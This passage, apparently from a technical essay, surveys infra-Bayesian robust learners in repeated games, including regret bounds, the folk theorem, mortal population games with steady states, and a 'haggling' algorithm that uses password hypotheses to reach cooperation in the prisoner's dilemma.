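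In the prisoner's dilemma, an infra-RDP with two states can record whether the learner cooperated or defected in the previous round. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability at least 0.9 after the learner cooperates, and may do anything after the learner defects. Always cooperating then guarantees 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per round in the long run. Always defecting guarantees 1, and alternating guarantees (2.8 + 0)/2 = 1.4. So the learner can find cooperation worthwhile without knowing how the partner responds to defection.

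A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret approaches 0 under every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. Not every class of infra-RDPs is learnable, but a finite or countable class is learnable if all its members are communicating, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the adversary does.

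For a finite class, the learner can start with the hypothesis whose best policy has the highest worst-case reward, and follow that policy. If the reward over a long period is clearly lower than this worst case, the learner discards the hypothesis and tries the next. The learner will almost certainly never discard a true hypothesis, so it never has to accept less than the true hypothesis's worst-case reward. Time spent on false hypotheses does not permanently reduce the learner's reward, because the learner can return to any state of the true hypothesis. For a countable class, the learner considers more and more hypotheses as γ rises.

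This argument fails for the strategy Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. As an infra-RDP, Grim has two states, and no action leads back from the second to the first. A learner that knows it is facing Grim cooperates. But suppose its class also contains an opponent that always cooperates, against which defection earns 3 per round. The learner can tell the two opponents apart only by defecting.

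Let τ be the number of rounds before the learner's first defection, and let w = 1 − γ^τ be those rounds' share of the total discount weight. Against Grim, the learner earns 2 per round before it defects and about 1 afterwards, when it could have earned 2 throughout, so its regret is about 1 − w. Against the unconditional cooperator, it earns 2 per round before it defects and at most 3 afterwards, when it could have earned 3 throughout, so its regret is at least w. The two regrets add up to about 1 or more, however patient the learner is. Even if the learner randomises the date of its first defection, its expected regret against at least one of these opponents is about 1/2 or more.

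In learning theory, a trap is a mistake that the learner cannot undo. Appel and Kosoy avoid traps by starting every episode from the same state, whatever happened in the last one. In a repeated game, nothing resets the opponent. If the class leaves out Grim, a learner that meets Grim may defect while exploring and earn 1 per round from then on. This is its maximin payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and it may be the most that a learner can guarantee with a class that leaves out Grim.

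### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent that uses infra-Bayesian updates. Its belief is a polytope of pairs (λμ, b), and the program stores only the corners, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. Updating never increases the number of corners.

In an initial check on four ordinary two-armed bandits, the agent had a single distribution as its belief and behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

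Aryal and colleagues then tested worst-case choice with two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 could change every round, within [0.3, 0.7] for the first arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picked the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of this range, where each arm's chance is at one end of its interval, picked either arm, depending on the corner. This comparison doesn't show much, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pick the second arm, as they acknowledge. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learned from its results in this experiment.

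In the main experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has prior probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm, but none for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, and a Bayesian agent that uses Thompson sampling. Regret here is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the actual world.

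| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Chance of a risky world in its prior | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
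| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right one. But when most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. It learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, so its regret kept growing by 0.4 per round. This is consistent with the bounds above, which compare the learner with V* instead of with the best policy for the actual world.

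Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box depending on what it expects the agent to do. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

The implementation handles only stateless problems, in which each round's outcome depends on the agent's current choice or policy and not on earlier rounds. It cannot represent a partner that plays tit-for-tat or the two-state partner above, so the experiments do not test how the agent would play a repeated game.

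### How much the guarantees rule out

One can object that a regret bound permits very foolish behaviour. Suppose a learner chooses in each round between a free action and one that costs 1, while its opponent either does nothing or fines it 10. The learner's actions have no effect on the fines, so the free action is clearly better. Consider a learner that takes the costly action as long as the opponent fines it in exactly every second round, and switches permanently to the free action once that pattern breaks.

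If this learner's hypotheses are intervals for the probability of a fine, its regret vanishes under all of them. Under a hypothesis that caps this probability below 1, a pattern of fines in every second round almost certainly breaks early. Under a hypothesis that allows a fine in every round, the adversary does more harm by always fining the learner, who then loses 10 per round, than by keeping up the pattern, where the learner loses an average of 6 per round (5 in fines and 1 for the wasted action). But a real opponent may well keep up the pattern, and then the learner wastes 1 per round forever. This doesn't violate any guarantee, because an average loss of 6 is still better than the 10 that the learner's only true hypothesis allows.

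Richer hypotheses help, even when they describe the opponent only partly. Suppose the opponent fines the learner in every round whose number is not divisible by a square greater than 1, which is about 61 per cent of rounds. No infra-RDP predicts this pattern exactly, but one with 36 states can express the hypothesis that no fines occur in rounds divisible by 4 or 9. Under that hypothesis, the adversary can fine the learner in at most two thirds of rounds, for an average loss of 6.67. A learner that wasted 1 per round on top of the fines in the actual pattern would lose 7.08 on average. Its regret would be about 0.41 per round, so a learner with vanishing regret under this hypothesis cannot keep wasting that much. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are precise and have finitely many states has no such guarantee, because all of its hypotheses make the pattern extremely unlikely.

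Still, nobody has shown which manageable class of hypotheses would rule out such waste in general. The difficulty arises whenever outcomes are better than the minimum the true hypotheses imply, because the learner can waste the surplus and still meet its guarantee.

The results since 2024 provide faster learning, wider classes and, in one case, a practical amount of computation, but they do not remove this objection because they all measure regret against the same worst-case value. The algorithms may behave better than their bounds guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm should avoid the waste in the first example if the costly and free actions are the two ends of a range of arms. Over a long block, alternating fines average one half whichever arm the learner plays. After a few blocks, the learner therefore expects about the same fines from every arm, and the free action scores highest.

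The same gap arises when two robust learners play each other. Each may be more generous than the other's hypotheses guarantee, and a regret bound does not require either learner to exploit that generosity. Predicting how they will play, which is the open problem, therefore requires further assumptions about their learning rules or the game.

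## Games in which worst-case learning has a known outcome

In some games, the players' individual guarantees are together enough to determine the outcome. Two-player zero-sum games are the clearest case. In other two-player games, the same guarantees lead to payoffs that some Nash equilibrium gives, but there are usually many such payoffs. With three players, the guarantees can lead to payoffs that no Nash equilibrium gives. Learning and equilibrium are linked much more closely if players never meet the same opponent twice.

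### Two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses, so r₂ = −r₁. Let v be player 1's maximin payoff, called the value of the game. By the minimax theorem, player 2 can hold player 1 to v, so player 2's maximin payoff is −v.

Suppose the players play T rounds and each player's regret against its maximin payoff is at most R. If player 1's expected total reward is G, player 2's is −G. Then:

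- G ≥ Tv − R, by player 1's guarantee;
- −G ≥ −Tv − R, by player 2's guarantee;
- so v − R/T ≤ G/T ≤ v + R/T.

For R = 100 and T = 10,000, player 1's average payoff is within 0.01 of the value. In matching pennies the value is 0, so the matcher's expected total after 10,000 rounds is between −100 and 100, out of a possible range of −10,000 to 10,000.

This derivation doesn't depend on how the players learn, so they may use different rules. One could use multiplicative weights while the other is a robust learner with a regret bound of the kind proved for single learners. The players also don't need to know their own rewards at the start. In the earlier version of matching pennies, the matcher gets 3 for winning with heads. If the mismatcher pays that larger prize and both learners have vanishing regret, the matcher's average reward will be close to 1/3 and the mismatcher's close to −1/3, even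 if neither knew about the larger prize at the start.

The same three-line proof works for discounted payoffs. If each player earns at least its maximin payoff minus ε, then U₁ is within ε of v. This settles the open problem for the payoffs of two-player zero-sum games, which approach (v, −v) as γ approaches 1. These are Nash payoffs, and they are Pareto-efficient because every outcome of a zero-sum game is.

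However, the players' behaviour need not look like an equilibrium. Suppose the matcher always shows heads while the mismatcher alternates between heads and tails. Over an even number of rounds, each wins half, so neither has any regret against its maximin payoff, even though the mismatcher could have won every round by always showing tails.

Vanishing external regret rules this out. If both players' external regret is at most R, no fixed action would have earned player 1 more than G + R, and G is at most Tv + R. So no action earns player 1 more than v + 2R/T per round against the frequencies with which player 2 chose its actions. With the numbers above, this bound is 0.02 in matching pennies, so the mismatcher showed heads in 49 to 51 per cent of rounds. The same argument gives the same range for the matcher.

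The argument becomes weaker as the players' interests start to overlap. Let v₁ and v₂ be their maximin payoffs and S the highest total that the two can earn in one round. Since each player gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run, player 1's long-run payoff lies between v₁ and S − v₂. The length of this interval is S − v₁ − v₂, which is 0 in a zero-sum game. If the only change to matching pennies is that the matcher gets 1.1 instead of 1 for matching on heads, the length is about 0.08. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt it is 2.

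### The folk theorem

To see which of the remaining payoffs are compatible with equilibrium, call a payoff vector feasible if the players can reach it by dividing the rounds among different combinations of actions. The folk theorem concerns feasible vectors that give every player more than its minmax payoff. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, present as classical, each such vector is the payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the players are patient enough. (This assumes that the players can base their actions on a public random signal. Without one, they can get as close to the vector as they like.)

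The proof describes the equilibrium directly. The players follow a sequence of actions that yields the desired payoffs. If one of them deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff forever. Suppose a player would get u in every round by following the sequence, could get at most M by deviating once, and has a minmax payoff of m. Deviating doesn't pay if

(1 − γ)M + γm ≤ u, or equivalently γ ≥ (M − u)/(M − m).

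For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this gives γ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff, because a player that best-responds to the others' actual policies gets at least that much. The theorem therefore describes almost the entire set of equilibrium payoffs. It does not always extend to payoffs exactly at the minmax level, and Fudenberg and Maskin mention a counterexample by Forges, Mertens and Neyman. But patient players can always support such payoffs with an ε-Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates then gains at most a little in one round.

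Carrying out the threat could also hurt the players who punish. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having both players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a limited number of rounds after any deviation. The problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent mutual defection is already an equilibrium.

### A guarantee that is too easy to meet

In two-player games, each player's minmax payoff, which is the folk theorem's threshold, equals its maximin payoff. Two learners with vanishing regret against their maximin payoffs therefore get feasible payoffs at or above that threshold in the limit. This means robust learners reach Nash payoffs in every two-player game, apart from the borderline cases. Kosoy calls this solution disappointing. A player that knows its own rewards can secure its maximin payoff without learning anything about what the other player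 wants or how it behaves.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how little the result rules out. The feasible payoffs form a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The points that give each player at least 1 form a smaller quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5). The smaller one has half the area of the larger, and in equilibrium patient players can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, every point in it.

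| Repeating pattern of play | First player's average | Second player's average | Nash payoff for patient players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Players take turns to defect alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both cooperate twice, then the first defects alone once | 2.33 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Both cooperate once, then the first defects alone twice | 2.67 | 0.67 | No |

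In the fourth pattern, the second player tolerates being exploited in every third round, because refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection. The pattern is already an equilibrium with γ = 0.9.

Getting a Nash payoff is also different from playing Nash policies. For example, a player of the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate in the first round and whenever its average reward so far is at least 1.5, and otherwise defect. Its regret against the maximin payoff of 1 per round is then at most 1, whatever the opponent does and however long the game lasts. This is because it can earn less than 1 only in rounds when it cooperates, and after the first round it cooperates only if it has already earned more than 1 per round on average.

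Two such players cooperate forever and earn 2 each per round, which is a Nash payoff. But their policies are not an equilibrium. If one player switched to repeating the pattern cooperate, cooperate, cooperate, defect, the other player's average would never fall below 1.5, so that player would keep cooperating. The deviator would earn 2.25 per round.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter benchmark that can detect this. The benchmark, repeated policy regret, is a version of policy regret that lets both the opponents' policies and the alternative policies change over time. If the alternatives include defecting in every fourth round, each of the two players above has a regret of at least 0.25 per round. Two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, have vanishing regret.

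Liu and colleagues show that repeated policy regret can vanish only under restrictions on how much the players remember and how much the alternatives vary. Under further conditions, players who all minimise it learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. In their experiments, minimising it led to more cooperation in games such as the stag hunt. But it doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Two players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma also have no such regret, since neither could do better against the other. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* instead looks for assumptions under which two robust learners typically reach efficient outcomes.

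### Three players

In three-player games, a player's guaranteed maximin payoff may be lower than her payoff in any equilibrium. The earlier game between Ann and her two opponents shows why. Ann, player 1, chooses L or R, and each opponent chooses 0 or 1. L gives her a payoff of 0 if the opponents play (0, 0) and 1 otherwise. R gives her 0 if they play (1, 1) and 1 otherwise.

As before, her maximin payoff is 1/2, which she guarantees by tossing a fair coin, and her minmax payoff is 3/4.

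Independent opponents cannot hold her expected payoff below 3/4. Suppose they play 0 with probabilities p and q. Her expected payoff is then 1 − pq from L and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) from R. Since p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4, the product of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most 1/16. So pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot both exceed 1/4, and at least one of L and R gives her 3/4 or more.

The folk theorem uses the threshold of 3/4. Fudenberg and Maskin follow the literature in excluding secret correlation between the punishers' actions, which they point out can force a player's payoff lower in games with three or more players. Informal statements of the theorem can obscure the difference. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), for instance, describes the threshold as the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself, which in this game would be 1/2.

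Three players can all meet their guarantees without reaching a Nash payoff. In one example, players 2 and 3 earn 0 whatever happens and alternate between (0, 0) and (1, 1), while player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round and earns 1/2 on average. No player has any regret against their maximin payoff, but every Nash equilibrium gives player 1 at least 3/4. In an equilibrium, player 1 would respond to the alternating pattern and win every round.

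No learning rule can raise the guarantee to 3/4. Whatever policy player 1 uses, there are opponents who play (0, 0) whenever player 1 is at least as likely to choose L as R, and (1, 1) otherwise. Player 1 then expects at most 1/2 in every round, even though these opponents' actions are independent, since they don't randomise. Knowing that its opponents randomise independently doesn't help a worst-case player either, because the worst case for any mixture of L and R is always a single pair of actions, which independent opponents can also play. To get 3/4, player 1 has to learn something about the probabilities its opponents use.

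Repetition alone does not let the opponents correlate in secret. Bavly and Peretz explain this in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019), using the same game with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Given any history, the opponents' next actions are independent. A player that remembers the entire history and knows the opponents' policies therefore always faces independent randomisation, and the threshold stays at 3/4.

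This changes if the players have limited memories. Suppose the opponents can recall k rounds and player 1 can recall m. The opponents can then play a long sequence in which their actions match at random. If m is less than 2k and player 1 looks only at the opponents' last m actions, it cannot predict the next pair and can earn only about 1/2. Player 1 might do better by using its own actions to store information about earlier rounds, but the opponents see those actions too.

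Bavly and Peretz prove that this kind of correlation is limited. When memories are long enough, the opponents can push player 1 below its usual minmax payoff by at most about 2√(ln|A| · k/m), where |A| is the number of combinations of actions in one round (eight in this game), k is the number of rounds the opponents remember, and m is the number player 1 remembers. If player 1 remembers about 830 times as many rounds as its opponents, this loss is at most 0.1, so its threshold is at least about 0.65. When memories are more nearly equal, the threshold can come close to the maximin payoff in some games. Whether a maximin guarantee is enough for a Nash payoff may therefore depend on how much the players can remember.

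The difference between the two thresholds also matters for computation. A player can find its maximin payoff quickly by linear programming. *Approximability and parameterized complexity of minmax values* (2008) proves that for three players with n actions each, approximating the minmax payoff to within 1/n^ε is NP-hard for any constant ε > 0, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. According to *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024), equilibria of repeated games are easy to compute for two players and hard for three or more, but become easy again if the punishers may correlate. Secret correlation lowers the threshold to the maximin payoff, so it would also extend the argument for two robust learners to any number.

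### Playing against strangers

The folk theorem allows so many outcomes because players can reward and punish each other over time. Very impatient players would care only about the current round, but they would have no reason to learn. Kosoy therefore proposed a setting in which players care about the long run but can't influence their future opponents.

In a mortal population game, each role in the stage game has its own very large population. In every round, players are randomly matched into groups with one player from each population, and each group plays the stage game once. Players remember only the rounds they have played themselves. After each round, each player dies with probability 1 − γ and is replaced by a newborn with an empty history. Players add up their rewards without discounting, but they live to receive a reward t rounds ahead only with probability γᵗ, so γ acts as a discount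 factor. With γ = 0.99, players live for 100 rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat does not sustain cooperation here because a player who always defects meets a new partner every time, and that partner knows nothing about its past. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a single defector could earn 3 in nearly every round. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for everyone to defect. Kosoy notes that cooperation becomes possible again if players can see each other's histories.

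### Why a steady state exists

A population's state at any time is a distribution over histories. Let μᵢ be this distribution for role i, and let μ stand for all of them together. After one more round, the new distribution is

Tᵢ(μ) = γ · T̂ᵢ(μ) + (1 − γ) · δ_∅,

where T̂ᵢ(μ) is the distribution after everyone has played and added the round to their history, and δ_∅ puts all its weight on the empty history. A fixed point is a state that satisfies μ = T(μ). Individuals still learn, age and die there, but the population as a whole looks the same in every round.

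Steady states are possible here because players die. Otherwise, their histories would keep growing and no state could recur. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) gives this reason for the lack of steady states in some earlier models of learning, which followed a single immortal player in each role.

A proof from 2023 that fixed points exist begins with the players' ages. If m(t) is the share of players who have lived through t rounds, the share in the next round is 1 − γ for t = 0 and γ · m(t − 1) for later ages. The only distribution that this leaves unchanged is

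ζ(t) = (1 − γ)γᵗ.

With γ = 0.99, 1 per cent of players are newborn and about 37 per cent have lived through at least 100 rounds. Any other age distribution approaches this one, ζ, because the distance between them is multiplied by γ in every round.

The proof then considers only states with this age distribution. They form a convex set, since a mixture of two such states has the same age distribution. The set is also compact, which means roughly that any infinite sequence of states in it has a subsequence that approaches a state in the set. Compactness follows from the restriction on ages, because only a share γᵗ of players can have histories of t rounds or more. The rest have one of finitely many shorter histories, so finitely many numbers describe the state almost completely. Without the restriction, the histories in a sequence could become longer and longer and approach no finite history.

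The map T is continuous on this set. Two close states may differ greatly in how the oldest players behave, but these players are too few to affect the next round much. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a compact convex set of this kind to itself has a fixed point. So at least one steady state exists for any policies the players might use and any γ below 1.

### From steady states to Nash equilibria

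At a fixed point, a player's opponents look independent and identically distributed. The stranger who takes role j in a given round has history h with probability μⱼ(h) and then chooses action a with probability πⱼ(a | h). The overall probability of meeting action a is therefore

pⱼ(a) = Σₕ μⱼ(h) · πⱼ(a | h).

This is the same in every round because the state does not change. The player meets new opponents each time, so earlier rounds don't affect the next one and the player cannot change p. Chance also draws the opponents in different roles separately, so their actions are independent. The difference between maximin and minmax payoffs, which was a problem with three players, is therefore not a problem here.

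A short calculation connects this to Nash equilibrium. The weight of a player's t-th round in its lifetime payoff is (1 − γ)γᵗ, on the scale of a single round. This is also the share of the population with age t. The expected payoff of a newborn in role i therefore equals rᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ), the payoff from the average play of all the populations. If learning costs the player at most ε compared with a best response to p₋ᵢ, then

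rᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) ≥ rᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) − ε for every action a.

So the populations' average play is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the stage game. As γ approaches 1, lives become longer, and a learner that does well against fixed distributions spends a vanishing share of its life learning. Therefore ε goes to 0, and the fixed points approach Nash equilibria.

Very simple learners, such as fictitious players, meet this condition. A robust learner can come close with only a few hypotheses. In the stag hunt, it could divide the range of probabilities of stag into 50 intervals of width 0.02. The interval containing the true probability guarantees a payoff within 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 of the best possible, so a learner with vanishing regret under that hypothesis loses at most about 0.08 per round in the long run. A hypothesis about strangers can be true here without describing how they learn, because only their average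 behaviour matters.

Suppose hunters choose stag in their first round, and afterwards whenever at least three quarters of their past partners have chosen stag. There is a fixed point where everyone hunts stag, and another where almost everyone hunts rabbit. In the second, newborns still hunt stag once, so with γ = 0.99 just over 1 per cent of hunters choose stag in any round. The average payoff is then 2.97, while always hunting rabbit would earn 3, so ε is 0.03.

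An earlier economics paper, *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), found similar results for Bayesian players with finite lives who meet at random and see only what happens in their own matches. Players may move in sequence, so a player does not see how an opponent would have reacted to a different move. If players never experiment, a steady state may be a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Patient players with long lives experiment enough to find out whether they could gain by deviating, which rules out such steady states.

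Fudenberg and He use the same age distribution as Kosoy, but their players also discount future rewards by a separate factor δ, so the order in which the two factors approach 1 matters. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) explains that lifetimes must grow first, so that players spend most of their lives using what they have learned instead of experimenting. Kosoy's players know their own rewards and see every action, so they do not need to experiment and γ alone is enough. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) states more generally that when players meet anonymous opponents at random and fully observe their strategies, fairly simple rules perform well in the worst case, and every steady state is an equilibrium.

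### Whether play reaches a steady state

Schauder's theorem shows only that a fixed point exists. Nobody has proved that populations of learners converge to one in general games, even from almost every starting state. Opponents look identically distributed only at a fixed point, so if their average play keeps rising, falling or cycling, the assumptions behind the Nash result do not hold.

Fudenberg and He avoid this difficulty by studying only steady states. They consider it plausible that players will believe the population is stable as long as this is nearly true, but expect them to abandon the belief if they see a strong trend or a rapid cycle. Robust learners could have hypotheses that allow for such changes, but how populations of these learners would behave is another open question.

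If all populations except one stayed constant, the remaining one would approach a steady state. After t rounds, only a share γᵗ of its members would have been born before the start, and the rest would have faced the same opponents since birth. The difficulty is that the populations all change at once, and each responds to changes in the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who know their own rewards and never choose a dominated action defect from the first round on. For two-player zero-sum games, Kosoy argues that robust learners with suitable priors are certain to converge, because each can learn to guarantee its maximin payoff. This argument determines their average payoffs over time, as in the derivation for two fixed players, but it doesn't rule out that the frequencies of their actions keep moving around the equilibrium. She thinks convergence probably extends to nearly zero-sum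 games and hopes it holds much more widely.

Even if populations always converged, one would still have to find out which fixed point they reach. In the stag hunt example, a population that starts with only newborns will hunt stag forever. A population whose members have met almost only rabbit hunters will stay near a second fixed point, and its newborns will soon learn to hunt rabbit too. A third fixed point lies between these two, near the mixed equilibrium in which hunters choose stag with probability 3/4. It probably does not attract nearby states, because a slight rise in the number of stag hunters leads more later players to hunt stag. Kosoy asks whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a fixed point and which fixed points attract the states around them, but neither question has a general answer yet.

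## Haggling: how worst-case learners might reach efficient outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma, two learners that each secure their maximin payoff may earn anything from 1 to 2.5 points per round. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes a kind of robust learner and argues that two of them will usually reach an efficient outcome within this range. These learners begin with high demands and lower them only when the other player's behaviour proves them unrealistic, much as people do when haggling over a price. The essay proves a guarantee for a single learner of this kind, but its claim about what several achieve together is still a conjecture.

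### The algorithm

Each agent has a finite set H of hypotheses about the other agents and a prior over H. Different agents may have different sets and different priors. Every agent follows the same five steps:

1. Find all hypotheses in H that are consistent with play so far.
2. Keep only those with the highest value, which is the payoff that the best policy guarantees if the hypothesis is true.
3. Draw one of these at random, with probabilities proportional to the prior.
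4. Work out the optimal policy for it.
5. Follow this policy until the others do something that the hypothesis rules out, then return to step 1.

The agent is pessimistic in how it values each hypothesis, because it assumes the worst case, but optimistic in always acting on the most favourable hypothesis that remains. "Upper confidence bound" bandit algorithms use the same kind of optimism.

The hypotheses are a special kind of infra-RDP that the essay calls sharp. For each state and action, a sharp hypothesis lists the observations that may occur and leaves their probabilities open. For example, "the partner plays tit-for-tat" is sharp because it allows exactly one observation in each state, whereas "the partner cooperates with probability at least 0.9" isn't sharp because it restricts a probability. A single observation that isn't on the list refutes a sharp hypothesis, so step 1 requires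 no statistics.

Every agent's set of hypotheses includes ⊤ ("top"), the hypothesis that anything may happen. The agent acts on ⊤ only after every hypothesis with a higher value has failed.

The hypotheses must also be resettable, which means that the agent can return to the starting state from any state. This excludes hypotheses with traps, such as Grim.

### Passwords

The essay's argument for cooperation relies on what it calls password hypotheses. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a hypothesis says that the partner will begin to cooperate once the agent has made a certain sequence of moves, the password, and will continue for as long as the agent cooperates too. A password with n letters requires states 0 to n, which count the letters entered so far. One way to fill in the details is this:

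- In states 0 to n − 1, the partner may do anything. The next letter of the password takes the agent to the next state, and any other move takes it back to state 0.
- In state n, the partner cooperates if the agent does, and the state stays the same. If the agent defects, the partner may do anything, and the state returns to 0.

The best policy is to enter the password and then cooperate forever. This is worth about 2 per round to a patient agent, because the few rounds spent on the password have little effect on the average.

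Each agent only considers it possible that some sequence works as a password, and the agents do not agree on one beforehand. When they start cooperating depends on the password's length, so passwords of different lengths give them many chances to start in the same round.

In a more general version, the password leads to a repeating cycle of outcomes. For example, both players might cooperate for two rounds, and then the partner defects alone for one. This hypothesis is worth (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33 per round.

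### Two runs of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each agent holds just three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Best policy | Value for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| The partner always cooperates | Always defect | 3 |
| The partner cooperates after a password | Enter the password, then cooperate | 2 |
| Anything may happen | Always defect | 1 |

In the first run, both agents have the password D, a single defection. Both start with the most favourable hypothesis and defect in round 1. Each sees the other defect, discards that hypothesis and turns to its password. The state of a hypothesis depends on everything the agent has done so far, so the defection in round 1 counts as entering the password. Both therefore cooperate in round 2, see the cooperation they expected, and continue to cooperate forever.

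In the second run, the second agent's password is DD instead.

| Round | First agent acts on | Second agent acts on | Moves | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner always cooperates | Partner always cooperates | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Password D, complete | Password DD, half entered | C, D | 0, 3 |
| 3 | Anything may happen | Password DD, complete | D, C | 3, 0 |
| 4 onwards | Anything may happen | Anything may happen | D, D | 1, 1 |

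The first agent offers to cooperate one round before the second is ready. By the time the second agent offers, the first has given up, and both defect forever.

More passwords would have given them another chance. Suppose the first agent also holds the password CD, the second also holds C, and each tries these only after its first password fails. By the end of round 3, the first agent has played D, C, D, completing CD, and the second has played D, D, C, completing C. Both cooperate from round 4 on.

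Even in the successful first run, each agent is partly wrong about the other. According to its hypothesis, if it ever broke off cooperation, defecting once more would restore it. In fact, the partner would fall back on ⊤ and defect forever. Neither agent discovers this, because neither breaks off cooperation. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, their beliefs only have to fit the play they observe.

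### What one agent can guarantee

The essay's first proposition concerns a single agent in any environment. If some hypothesis h in H allows the true environment and has a positive prior, the agent's payoff in the limit as γ approaches 1 is at least the value of h.

Since the agent never discards h, any other hypothesis h′ that it acts on must be worth at least as much. Suppose play under h′ returns to a state where it has been before. The rewards in between must then average at least about the value of h′. Otherwise Murphy could repeat that stretch forever and hold the agent below the value that its policy guarantees. Only rounds outside such loops can be worse, and there are few of them because each hypothesis has finitely many states. The essay bounds the total loss by

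3(1 − γ) · |H| · N² · R,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the largest difference between two rewards. For the second agent in the failed run, |H|, N and R are all 3, so the bound is 243(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9999, this is about 0.024 per round.

The second proposition extends the guarantee to the countable set of all sharp resettable infra-RDPs. The agent considers more hypotheses as γ approaches 1, but their number grows slowly enough for the loss to vanish.

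This construction uses a different policy for each γ. The essay leaves open whether a single policy could work for all of them. Such an agent would have to keep adding hypotheses as it played, and occasionally a new one would lead it to abandon a cooperative cycle and try for a higher payoff. This could refute the hypotheses its partners' cooperation depended on. The hope in the essay is that the agents would settle down again with longer passwords.

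Neither proposition implies that agents will cooperate. In the failed run above, ⊤ was the only true hypothesis either agent held, so each was guaranteed only 1 per round, which it received.

### What two agents may achieve together

When agents using this algorithm have finitely many hypotheses, each can change its policy only finitely often. After the last change, both follow fixed policies with finitely many states, so their play always converges to a repeating sequence of moves, which the essay calls a stable cycle.

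The essay calls the value of an agent's current hypothesis its demand. In a stable cycle, patient agents earn on average at least what they demand, by the same argument about loops as in the proof. The final demands must therefore be jointly achievable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cannot both end up demanding 3, but they can both end up demanding 2, or both demanding 1.

The first conjecture is that in games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, such as the stag hunt, the agents will reach that outcome with a probability that approaches 1 as the maximum number of states in their hypotheses grows. The conjecture assumes that passwords keep at least a fixed share α of every agent's prior and that password lengths vary enough.

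The essay's argument for this conjecture is that the agents have many more passwords to try than ways to finish in different rounds. Two actions allow 2,046 passwords of one to ten letters. If two agents each complete a password within ten rounds, there are only 100 combinations of finishing times, and in ten of these they finish together. The number of passwords doubles with each extra letter, while the number of combinations grows only with the square of the length. The agents should therefore finish in the same round before they run out of passwords. Lengths need to vary because agents whose passwords all had the same length could keep finishing one round apart.

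This argument is heuristic because it treats the finishing times as nearly random. One failed offer can also refute many passwords at once, all the ones that the agent's earlier moves happened to complete.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder because it has many efficient outcomes, and the agents disagree about which is best. They first try hypotheses worth about 3, under which they can exploit the other almost all the time. As these fail, their demands fall too. The essay describes what then depends on their priors:

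- If the agents are similar, both demands reach 2 at about the same time, and the agents may settle on mutual cooperation.
- If the first agent has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster. They may then settle on a cycle in which both usually cooperate but the second sometimes defects alone. With one such defection in every three rounds, the first earns 1.33 and the second 2.33.
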